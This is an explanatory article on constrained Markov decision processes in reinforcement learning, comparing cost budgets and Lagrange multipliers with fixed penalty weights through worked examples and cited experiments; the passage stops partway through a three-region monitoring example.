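# Constrained Markov decision processes: cost budgets in place of penalty terms in reinforcement learning

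## Markov decision processes with a cost budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly to collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separately measured cost within a budget. The model comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as queues and communication networks. It is also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. A program that only maximizes reward may cause damage in the process. Its designer can either subtract a penalty for damage from the reward or leave the reward unchanged and set a limit on the damage, and the CMDP is the usual way to formalize that limit.

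### The definition

An ordinary Markov decision process has no budget. At each time step, the learner is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a, and not on the earlier history, which is what "Markov" means. Each step also yields a numerical reward r(s,a).

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. A randomised policy draws its action by lot, with probabilities π(a|s). An episode is one complete run of the task, from a starting state to its end. Since chance enters at several points, the same policy earns different amounts in different episodes, and the usual way to grade it is by an average:

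J_R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over episodes, including their random starting states. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end. Solving an ordinary Markov decision process means finding a policy π that maximizes J_R(π).

A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost c(s,a), which measures harm or rule-breaking. Its expected discounted total, J_C(π), has the same formula as J_R(π) with c in place of r. The designer then states a cost budget d, and the problem becomes:

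maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if its cost, averaged over episodes, stays within the budget. There may be several costs, each with its own budget, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in that general form. Other versions of the model limit the probability of a high cost, or the cost of the worst episodes.

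### A courier robot

Suppose a courier robot makes the same delivery many times and chooses one of two routes on each trip. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. The slow route has a reward of 6 and no cost. The budget allows an average cost of at most 1 per trip. Each trip is an episode with one state and one decision, so discounting has no effect.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is 4p. Reward rises with p, so the robot should take the fast route as often as the budget allows. The budget requires 4p ≤ 1, so the best choice is p = 1/4, which gives an expected reward of 7.

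| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast on a quarter of trips | 7 | 1 | Yes, exactly |
| Fast on half of trips | 8 | 2 | No |
| Always fast | 10 | 4 | No |

### Origins in operations research

The standard reference on such problems is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, published in 1999. It covers problems in which a single controller has several objectives. Routledge, the publisher, gives as examples minimising delays and loss probabilities and maximising throughput. One chapter covers controlling a single-server queue.

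Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* traces the practical need for constraints to telecommunications. Telephone, data and television networks had long run separately. Once engineers began to send voice, video and data over one network, each kind of traffic needed its own bounds on delay and loss, and deciding whether to admit another call became much harder. Under Asynchronous Transfer Mode, one architecture of the time, a network operator could guarantee such bounds for a session by contract, as long as the sender kept to agreed limits on its own traffic. Carrying more traffic for other customers does not make up for breaking such a contract, and a constraint expresses this more directly than a weighted sum does.

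### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The courier's problem took two lines of algebra because it contains a single decision. With many states the algebra gets tangled, since a different action now changes which states come later, and the action probabilities end up multiplying one another. The remedy is to solve for a different unknown, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action:

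x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes all the entries add up to 1, so x(s,a) is the share of its (discounted) time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Multiplying each share by the reward earned there, and adding up, recovers the total reward. The same goes for cost:

(1 − γ) J_R(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

(1 − γ) J_C(π) = Σ x(s,a) c(s,a)

Both sums run over all state-action pairs and are linear in x. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives these identities and most of their consequences.

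Not every table of shares is possible, because a policy cannot spend time in a state that it never reaches. The time spent in a state has to match the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, then for every state s:

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

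Any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing x(s,a) by the total time spent in s gives such a policy, π(a|s). (In a state that the policy never visits, any action will do.) The same division, applied to the occupancy measure of a policy that uses the full history, gives a policy that depends only on the current state. Both policies have the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected reward and expected cost, so memory offers no advantage in a CMDP of this kind.

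The constrained problem is now to choose x ≥ 0 to maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), subject to the equations above and to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ) d. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and standard software routinely solves such problems. The factor (1 − γ) is easy to omit by mistake. Kushwaha and colleagues give the budget as d alone, although their x is scaled to sum to 1. With γ = 0.99, this error would make the budget 100 times too large.

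For the courier, the program has two unknowns, the shares of fast and slow trips, x(fast) and x(slow). They add up to 1, the objective is 10x(fast) + 6x(slow), and the budget constraint is 4x(fast) ≤ 1. The solution is again a quarter fast trips and three quarters slow trips.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The courier has only two deterministic policies. "Always fast" exceeds the budget and "always slow" earns 6, so a robot that cannot randomise loses one unit of reward. For any budget strictly between 0 and 4, the best policy randomises between the two routes.

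An ordinary Markov decision process never requires a randomised policy. With one score to maximise, choosing randomly between two actions earns the average of what they earn separately, which cannot exceed the better of the two. The linear program leads to the same conclusion through an argument that extends to budgets. The possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at one or more of its corners. A corner has at most as many non-zero entries as there are equations, and there is one equation per state. Every state that the policy visits has at least one non-zero entry. At a corner, each visited state therefore has exactly one action, so the policy is deterministic.

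A budget cuts through the solid and creates new corners along the cut. Because the budget adds one linear condition, each new corner can have one more non-zero entry, which means one extra action in one state. The courier's solid is a line from "always slow" to "always fast", and the budget cuts it a quarter of the way along.

An optimal policy therefore needs little randomness. With n budgets, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, a result that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits to Altman's book. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 paper, had proved a version for problems with countably infinite states. Given M constraints and at least one feasible policy, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. Another way to randomise is to pick one deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. Piunovskiy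 and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, proved for a broad class of problems that a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough for J constraints. The courier's mixture picks "always fast" with probability one quarter and "always slow" with probability three quarters.

Budgets also make the best policy depend on where episodes begin. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is optimal from every starting point. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state counterexample for the constrained case. In the left state the learner can stay, which scores 0 on both reward and a second signal, or move right, which scores +1 on reward and −1 on the second signal. In the right state it can only stay, for +1 on both. The second signal must average at least 0, and only the first step counts (γ =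 0). Episodes that start on the right raise the second signal's average, which allows some episodes that start on the left to lower it. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those and earns 0.5 on average, twice what the best feasible deterministic policy earns. If only half start on the left, it can move right every time. Because the best behavior in the left state depends on how often episodes start in the right state, the state-by-state methods that solve ordinary Markov decision processes do not carry over unchanged.

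Randomised policies can be hard to defend in practice. The same post acknowledges that when chance decides what a customer sees on a website, or how a car drives, people will ask who is accountable and why it happened. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choice reproducible, but this addresses only part of the objection. The courier could instead take the fast route on every fourth trip and meet the same average without randomness, but this requires a counter that carries over from one episode to the next.

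Requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the reward, and it also makes the problem harder to solve. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The proof turns a map of N points into a decision process in which each action follows a road to the next point, and leaving one chosen point gives a reward of 1. Two constraints together require the discounted total to equal the value it would have if the traveller returned to that point every N steps. A deterministic policy can meet them only by visiting all N points once each before returning, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem. If randomised policies are allowed and all signals share one discount factor, the question becomes whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

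### From tables to neural networks

The linear program needs a complete table of transition probabilities and has one unknown for every state-action pair. A robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states, and its designers seldom know the probabilities. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) noted that linear programming could solve finite problems with known models, but that methods for high-dimensional control were lacking. Deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy as a neural network and improves it from sampled experience, had by then produced strong results on Atari games, robot locomotion and Go. However, its methods left the learner free to try any behaviour that raised the reward. An industrial arm that learns to assemble a product this way could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

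In 2007, Uchibe and Doya published a method for learning under constraints that corrected the direction of each update whenever a constraint was active. Chow and co-workers proposed another in 2015 that learned the trade-off between return and risk along with the policy. Achiam and colleagues later aimed to keep every policy during training, as well as the final one, close to the budget. They trained networks with thousands of parameters on simulated locomotion tasks for this purpose.

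Two years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the CMDP framework "the de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable in constrained reinforcement learning. They proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without unacceptable errors along the way. In their account, the budget d is a threshold that a human chooses, not one derived from the mathematics. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, still start from the CMDP definition, though they object that methods of this family bound only the expected cost. Most of those methods never compute an occupancy measure. They multiply the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the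 result from the reward. The algorithm adjusts this weight during training.

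## What a cost budget asks for and what a penalty weight asks for

A designer can also choose the weight on cost before training and leave it alone. The learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with a single score:

maximise J_R(π) − w J_C(π) over all policies π

The penalty weight w is a fixed exchange rate between cost and reward. At w = 0.5, the learner accepts an extra unit of cost whenever it brings more than half a unit of reward. The formula contains no budget. The finished policy's cost depends on w and on the trade-offs available in the task, so the designer has to train the policy and measure its cost.

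For the courier robot, a fast trip now scores 10 − 4w and a slow trip scores 6. The best policy always takes the fast route if w is below 1, for an average cost of 4, and always takes the slow route if w is above 1, for an average cost of 0. If w is exactly 1, the routes tie and every mixture of them is equally good, including the optimal policy under the budget, which takes the fast route on a quarter of trips.

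The weight also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose the courier's owner doubles the value of every delivery, so the rewards become 20 and 12. The two routes now tie at w = 2 instead of w = 1. With a weight of 1.5, the robot used to take the slow route, but now it takes the fast one every time. A budget of 1 still means an average cost of 1 after the rewards double.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated tasks for constrained learning, makes the same comparison with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

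*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, reports that most work under constraints still relies on fixed weights, which researchers tune beforehand by hand or by a search over settings. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against this habit throughout deep learning, but only for non-negotiable requirements, such as a safety level or a device's memory limit. They hold that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default for these requirements because there may be no weight that gives the right answer, a good weight takes a lot of work to find, and the requirement itself no longer appears in the problem.

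### When no weight gives the right answer

A fixed weight does work in some cases. If the loss and the constraint function are both convex (bowl-shaped, roughly), the constrained optimum also minimises a weighted sum of the two, provided that the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier at that optimum. Deep networks seldom have convex losses. To show what can then go wrong, Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with one variable, which they adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova:

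minimise cos x over 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε

The limit ε lies between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is x = arcsin ε, where sin x reaches the limit. For ε = 0.5 this is x = π/6, where the loss cos x is about 0.87.

The penalised version drops the limit and minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed weight c. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the minimum is at one of the two ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The minimum is therefore at x = π/2 when c is below 1, where sin x = 1 and the constraint is violated, and at x = 0 when c is above 1, where sin x = 0 and the loss is 1, higher than necessary. When c = 1, the two ends tie.

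Using the Lagrange multiplier as the weight does not help. The multiplier is c = tan(π/6), or about 0.58, because that value makes the derivative of the weighted sum zero at x = π/6. But the sum's graph is an arch with its top at this point, so a program that minimises the sum moves away to x = π/2.

The general difficulty comes from the shape of the curve that shows the lowest achievable loss at each level of the constraint function. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line up from below until it touches this curve, with the weight as the slope. Where the curve bulges upward, away from the line, no slope will make the line touch it. *AutoScale* (2025), which deals with training one network on several tasks, notes the same limitation. To check for a bulge at the required level, one must know the curve there, which, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, means solving the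 constrained problem first.

The example carries over only partly to CMDPs, because policies may randomise. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average sin x of 0.5 and an average cos x of 0.5, much better than 0.87. Such mixtures flatten the bulges in the trade-off curve, which is why duality theory gives more favourable results for fixed weights in CMDPs than the example does. A single network with one set of parameters cannot mix policies in this way.

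Adjusting the weight during training does not automatically solve the problem either. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct x at every limit they tested, but only after they damped the multiplier updates. With plain updates, x either oscillated around the solution or stuck at one end of the interval. They accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge and that damping adds settings of its own, but they argue that a penalised deep-learning problem is just as noisy and non-convex, so using a penalty only moves the difficulty into the choice of weight.

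### The search for a weight

To measure the effort that choice requires, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. They penalised the share of active connections and searched for the right weight by bisection. After two runs to bracket the target, they repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale until a network came within one percentage point of 50%.

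| Training run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Gallego-Posada and co-workers showed in 2022 that a constrained method can reach such a target in one run. The seven runs show how long the search for a weight can take, but they are weaker evidence that a poor weight does harm, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all of them, including the run that removed three quarters of the connections. The sixth network met the limit, and the seventh exceeded it by half a point.

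The second experiment has a clearer penalty for missing the target. It uses a linear classifier and 400 points split equally between two classes. The classifier must give the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, which conflicts with accuracy because only half of the points belong to that class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed penalty weights, then used the same values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. The step size sets how far the multiplier moves after each violation.

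None of the 20 fixed weights produced the target average probability of 70%. The 14 smallest, up to a weight of 1, left it between 50% and 54%. The next weight, 2.15, raised it to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. With a learned multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached 70%, at an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier did not grow enough before training ended.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Their results suggest it would be about 1.83, where the multiplier settled in all the successful runs. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a fixed weight can solve this problem, but it shows that the acceptable weights lie in a narrow range, whereas step sizes that differ by a factor of more than 10,000 all lead to the same multiplier.

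The extra computation was small. Over five runs, the median training time rose by 5.2% on the classification task (5.40 to 5.68 seconds) and by 1.6% on the digit network (8.17 to 8.30 minutes). These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

Tuning gets harder with several requirements, because the designer has to choose the weights jointly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a navigation task like those in video games. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker alone, all seven runs met the requirement and many also navigated well. With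 the marker and the lava, only 2 of 49 runs met both requirements and navigated well, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 runs met them all and navigated well.

When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints together, their Lagrangian learner met the limits but failed to navigate. It succeeded after they added another constraint requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. "Safe RLHF", which presents a method for training language models, also compares a learned multiplier with seven fixed weights.

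A penalty weight that suits one task may fail on another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept at least 75% of the unpenalised return. In CarGoal, a driving task, even a weight of 0.3 lowered the return below that threshold.

The main objection is that fixed weights often do well enough. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, trained networks on several tasks at once and found that fixed weights could compete with specialised methods that rebalance the tasks during training. However, they knew of no accurate way to predict those weights, and a grid search becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Their setting also has no budgets. Doing slightly worse on one task may be acceptable there if the network does better on another, but such a gain does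 not make up for exceeding a hard limit.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed penalty weights with two rules for learning a multiplier. On each of eight simulated robot tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and picked the best weight for each of two cost budgets. No method was consistently best, and the best weight varied with both the task and the budget. In one task with a budget of 25, the chosen fixed weight gave an average cost of 4.75, far below the budget, while the learned multipliers gave 19.9 and 23.4. In another task, all three methods had average costs above 25. The fixed weights were competitive with the learned multipliers, but finding them took 250 training runs per task.

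Multipliers also need more careful tuning in reinforcement learning than they did with 400 points and a linear classifier. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the collection those eight tasks come from, warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. A high starting value for the multiplier makes early exploration safer but can prevent the learner from completing the task.

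### Whether anyone can see the requirement change

Ramirez and colleagues would object to the weighted sum even if the weight were perfect, because it weakens accountability. Suppose a classifier must treat two groups equally, with a fairness gap of zero. Its developer lowers the penalty weight, gains some accuracy, lets a small gap open and reports only the accuracy. This looks like routine tuning. Under a constraint, the developer would have to raise the stated limit above zero, and a reviewer could notice and contest the change. A stated limit is also a claim about the finished model that is either true or false.

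This argument applies only where there is a limit worth stating. Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties suit both soft preferences, such as for smoother movements, and rough proxies with no clear threshold. A hard limit on such a quantity would separate acceptable from unacceptable values more sharply than the problem justifies.

Real requirements can also be hard to put into numbers. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers had to train an unconstrained learner to see what costs were typical before they could choose a budget. Their remedy is to assign a cost of 1 whenever an unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The budget then limits the share of time spent on that behaviour, so a designer can set a limit, such as at most 1% of the time on lava, without a trial run. Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set budgets arbitrarily, although the same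 change in the budget can matter a great deal or hardly at all. For a simulated hopping robot, the return fell steeply as the cost dropped below about 25, but changed much less between 25 and 300.

The accountability argument also supports publishing a limit more strongly than it supports any particular training method. In the digit experiment, a stated limit of 50% guided the search over penalty weights, and anyone could have checked each network against it. A developer who announces a limit and tests the final model against it is accountable regardless of the training method. The constrained formulation helps by requiring the limit in the training problem, so nobody can forget to state it.

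### Penalties that charge only for the excess

The criticism of fixed weighted sums does not extend to every penalty. A weighted sum charges for each unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which charge only for violations. One such method solves:

maximise J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Here κ is again a fixed penalty weight, and the penalty is zero for every feasible policy. The courier can take the fast route on up to a quarter of its trips without a penalty, so it should take it at least that often. Above a quarter, each extra unit of average cost adds one unit of reward and κ units of penalty. For any κ above 1, whether 2 or 50, the best policy therefore takes the fast route on exactly a quarter of trips, which is the constrained optimum.

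Such a penalty is exact, meaning that some finite weight recovers the constrained optimum. Squaring the excess makes the penalty inexact. The courier's average cost would then be 1 + 1/(2κ), or 1.1 for κ = 5 and 1.01 for κ = 50, and no finite weight would bring it down to 1.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought exact penalties to CMDPs because they found multiplier methods too sensitive to the starting value and the learning rate. They prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. *CSPO* (2026) repeats this condition, but the courier example shows that κ should be strictly larger. The multiplier in that example is 1, and at κ = 1 every policy that takes the fast route on at least a quarter of trips earns the same score.

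The designer does not know the multiplier in advance, and setting κ very large is risky. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm estimates each update from data that the previous policy collected, and the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. They suggest either raising κ gradually up to a ceiling or putting the reward and cost estimates on a common scale so that one κ works across tasks. In their experiments, training was stable over a wide range of κ values.

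An exact penalty has a weight, κ, but it specifies the task in the same way as a constraint, because the designer states the budget d and κ only has to be large enough. The penalty can't be calculated trip by trip like an ordinary reward, because the excess depends on the average over episodes. If the courier robot were penalized for the excess on each trip separately, a fast trip would always be 3 over the budget and score 10 − 3κ. The robot would then go back to choosing the same route every time, except at a tie.

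Penalizing only the amount by which a constraint is exceeded has sometimes worked better than using Lagrange multipliers in deep networks. In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) describe two earlier studies, one on image segmentation and one on human pose estimation, in which simple squared penalties beat Lagrangian training. They attribute the poor Lagrangian results partly to instability from alternating between updates of the network and of the multipliers. But they also note that once a constraint is met, its penalty no longer affects training, so work on a competing constraint can break it again, and training may swing between the two. These results support penalizing violations, but they are not evidence for using a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost.

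### Learned and fixed weights in a simulated power plant

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) compares learned multipliers with fixed weighted sums on one control task. The plant is a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. The learner decides how closely to follow requests from the electricity grid to change output, including cuts of up to half. It earns more reward the closer it stays to the request, and it incurs a cost whenever one of two temperatures in the secondary cooling loop crosses its limit.

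Each temperature limit had its own multiplier, which started at zero and rose only while the policy violated the limit. Sun and colleagues never let it fall, so that the learner would not swing between safe and unsafe policies. For comparison, they trained learners with fixed weights from 0.1 to 0.5 and tested all of them on the reward minus the number of violations.

| Weight on violations | Share of time in violation | Reward minus violations |
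|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −251.8 |
| 0.1 | 36.98% | −1,600.3 |
| 0.2 | 9.23% | −746.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −261.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273.0 |

The learned multipliers did best on both measures. But the large failures occurred only at fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and the better fixed weights were close to the values the multipliers reached on their own. Sun and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. A weight of 0.5 led to more violations than 0.4, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may be noise. The firmer advantage of the learned multipliers is that they found a good weight without a search.

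These results come from a fast approximation of the plant, because a single run of the full simulator takes days. Sun and colleagues then tried an agent with learned multipliers on the full simulator, limiting how quickly it could change its commands. It followed the requested output until one of the temperatures approached its limit, when its commands began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant. Sun and colleagues suspect that the approximation, built from smooth changes in demand, did not capture how sharply the reactor's power responds to abrupt commands. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure as an objection to their position, since a constraint that holds in training may not hold on new data. They reply that a penalty offers no better protection. The power-plant study cannot confirm or refute that reply, because it reports no fixed-weight agent on the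 full simulator.

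## When a penalty weight can reproduce the constrained optimum

One formula, the Lagrangian, contains both a cost budget and a penalty weight:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrangian lowers a policy's score by λ for each unit of average cost above the budget d and raises it by λ for each unit below, where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is also the best policy under a fixed penalty weight w = λ. The remaining question is whether, for some λ, this policy is also the constrained optimum.

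### The constrained problem as a game

Imagine an opponent who sees the learner's policy and then picks λ to make the Lagrangian as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit and push the Lagrangian towards minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π). The constrained problem is therefore the same as:

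max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

In the dual problem, the opponent commits to λ first and the learner replies with the best policy for that weight:

min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ), where D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

In the dual, the policy is chosen after λ, and choosing second is never a disadvantage, so the dual value is at least as high as the best constrained reward. The difference between them is the duality gap. The dual is useful because computing D(λ) means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, and because D is convex in λ however complicated the policies are. With one budget, λ is a single number, so minimizing D is a one-dimensional search.

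For the courier robot, which takes the fast route with probability p, the Lagrangian is:

L = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1) = 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ)

| λ | Best reply | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 |
| 0.5 | Always fast | 8.5 |
| 1 | Any policy | 7 |
| 1.5 | Always slow | 7.5 |
| 2 | Always slow | 8 |

The lowest value of D is 7, which is what the best feasible policy earns, so the duality gap is zero. D reaches this minimum at λ = 1, where the two routes have the same penalized return. The multiplier therefore gives the optimal value but doesn't determine how often to take the fast route.

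### Why the gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero not only for the courier but for any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, under two conditions. The learner must be allowed to use any randomised policy, and at least one policy must have an average cost strictly below the budget. The second condition is called Slater's condition.

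The result is surprising because the usual duality theorems require expected reward to be a concave function of the action probabilities, and it is not. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it turns right at two junctions in a row, and a wrong turn ends the episode. If it turns right with probability q at each junction, its expected reward is q². Never turning right earns 0 and always turning right earns 1, so the average of the two is 1/2. The policy halfway between them, with q = 1/2, has an expected reward of 1/4, whereas a concave function would give at least 1/2.

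The proof avoids this problem by averaging occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. If half the episodes follow each policy, only the "always right" episodes reach the second junction. The policy with the averaged occupancy measure therefore turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second, and it earns 1/2.

The same step works in general. Let V(d) be the highest expected reward under a budget of d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets gives the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in that measure, so this policy earns the average of the two rewards, at a cost no higher than the average of the two budgets. The graph of V therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, so it cannot have the shape that makes every fixed weight fail in the cosine-sine example.

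Such a curve has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of that line. Then for every policy π:

J_R(π) ≤ V(J_C(π)) ≤ V(d) + λ* (J_C(π) − d)

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ V(d) for every policy π. The Lagrangian at λ* therefore never exceeds the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

Slater's condition excludes budgets at the edge of what is achievable, where the curve may rise vertically and no finite slope can serve as the multiplier. It also limits the size of λ*. If some policy earns R₀ and stays C below the budget, its Lagrangian at λ* is R₀ + λ*C, which cannot exceed V(d). Hence λ* ≤ (V(d) − R₀)/C. For the courier, "always slow" gives (7 − 6)/1 = 1, which is the exact multiplier. The exact penalties described earlier need a weight κ larger than the largest multiplier, so a designer who knows one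 such policy and an upper bound on the achievable reward can calculate a sufficient κ before training.

For finitely many states and actions, the argument is shorter because the linear program described earlier has no duality gap. The algorithm in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) is built on this fact.

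### One weight, many best policies

A zero duality gap means that the dual and constrained problems have the same optimal value. Whether a penalty weight also identifies the right policy depends on the shape of V near the budget. For the courier, V(d) = 6 + d for budgets between 0 and 4. A line with slope 1 touches this whole segment, so the routes tie at λ = 1.

Suppose the robot has a single route and can choose any speed v between 0 and 2, for a reward of 4v − v² and a cost of v. With a budget of 1, the best policy always drives at speed 1, and the slope of V at that budget is 2. With a penalty weight of 2, the score is 2v − v², which is highest only at v = 1, so the weight reproduces the constrained optimum. A small error in the weight changes the speed only slightly. At a weight of 2.1, for example, the robot drives at 0.95. The result differs from the courier's because V is curved at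 the budget here, whereas the courier's V is straight.

Paternain and colleagues described the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent because both trace out the same trade-off between objectives. Two years later, the same four researchers narrowed this claim in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They proved that every constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but pointed out that other policies may maximise it too. The learner can be sure of having found the optimum only if the maximiser is unique.

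Ties between policies at λ* are probably common. An ordinary Markov decision process never requires randomising, so some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. If only a randomised policy can use the full budget, that deterministic policy is not the constrained optimum but must tie with it. For this reason *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls it "seriously flawed" to find the best multiplier and then solve the ordinary problem it defines.

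The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, including always playing rock. But a player who always plays rock will lose once the opponent notices. The courier is in a similar position against an opponent who chooses λ. If the courier always goes fast, the Lagrangian is 10 − 3λ, and the opponent gains by raising λ. If it always goes slow, the Lagrangian is 6 + λ, and the opponent gains by lowering λ to 0. If it goes fast with probability p = 1/4, the Lagrangian is 7 for every λ, so the opponent can't gain by changing λ.

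With one budget, a designer can break the tie by hand, mixing "always fast" and "always slow" so that the cost equals the budget. The designer needs the budget again to calculate this mixture, because the weight alone does not specify it.

Another remedy is to change the score slightly so that each λ has exactly one best policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If the courier's bonus is 0.1 times its policy's entropy, its best policy for a given λ is p = 1/(1 + e^(40(λ − 1))), so p = 1/2 at λ = 1 and p = 1/4 at λ ≈ 1.027.

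One weight now gives the right policy, but it must be precise. At λ = 1.05, the robot takes the fast route on only 12% of trips. In general, the bonus also shifts the optimum slightly. With the bonus, Lu and colleagues can prove that their algorithm's single final policy is close to optimal in both reward and constraints. Unlike most earlier proofs of this kind, theirs does not assume that an episode could start in any state.

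### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that weights fail in a task with several states and two requirements. An agent moves among three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

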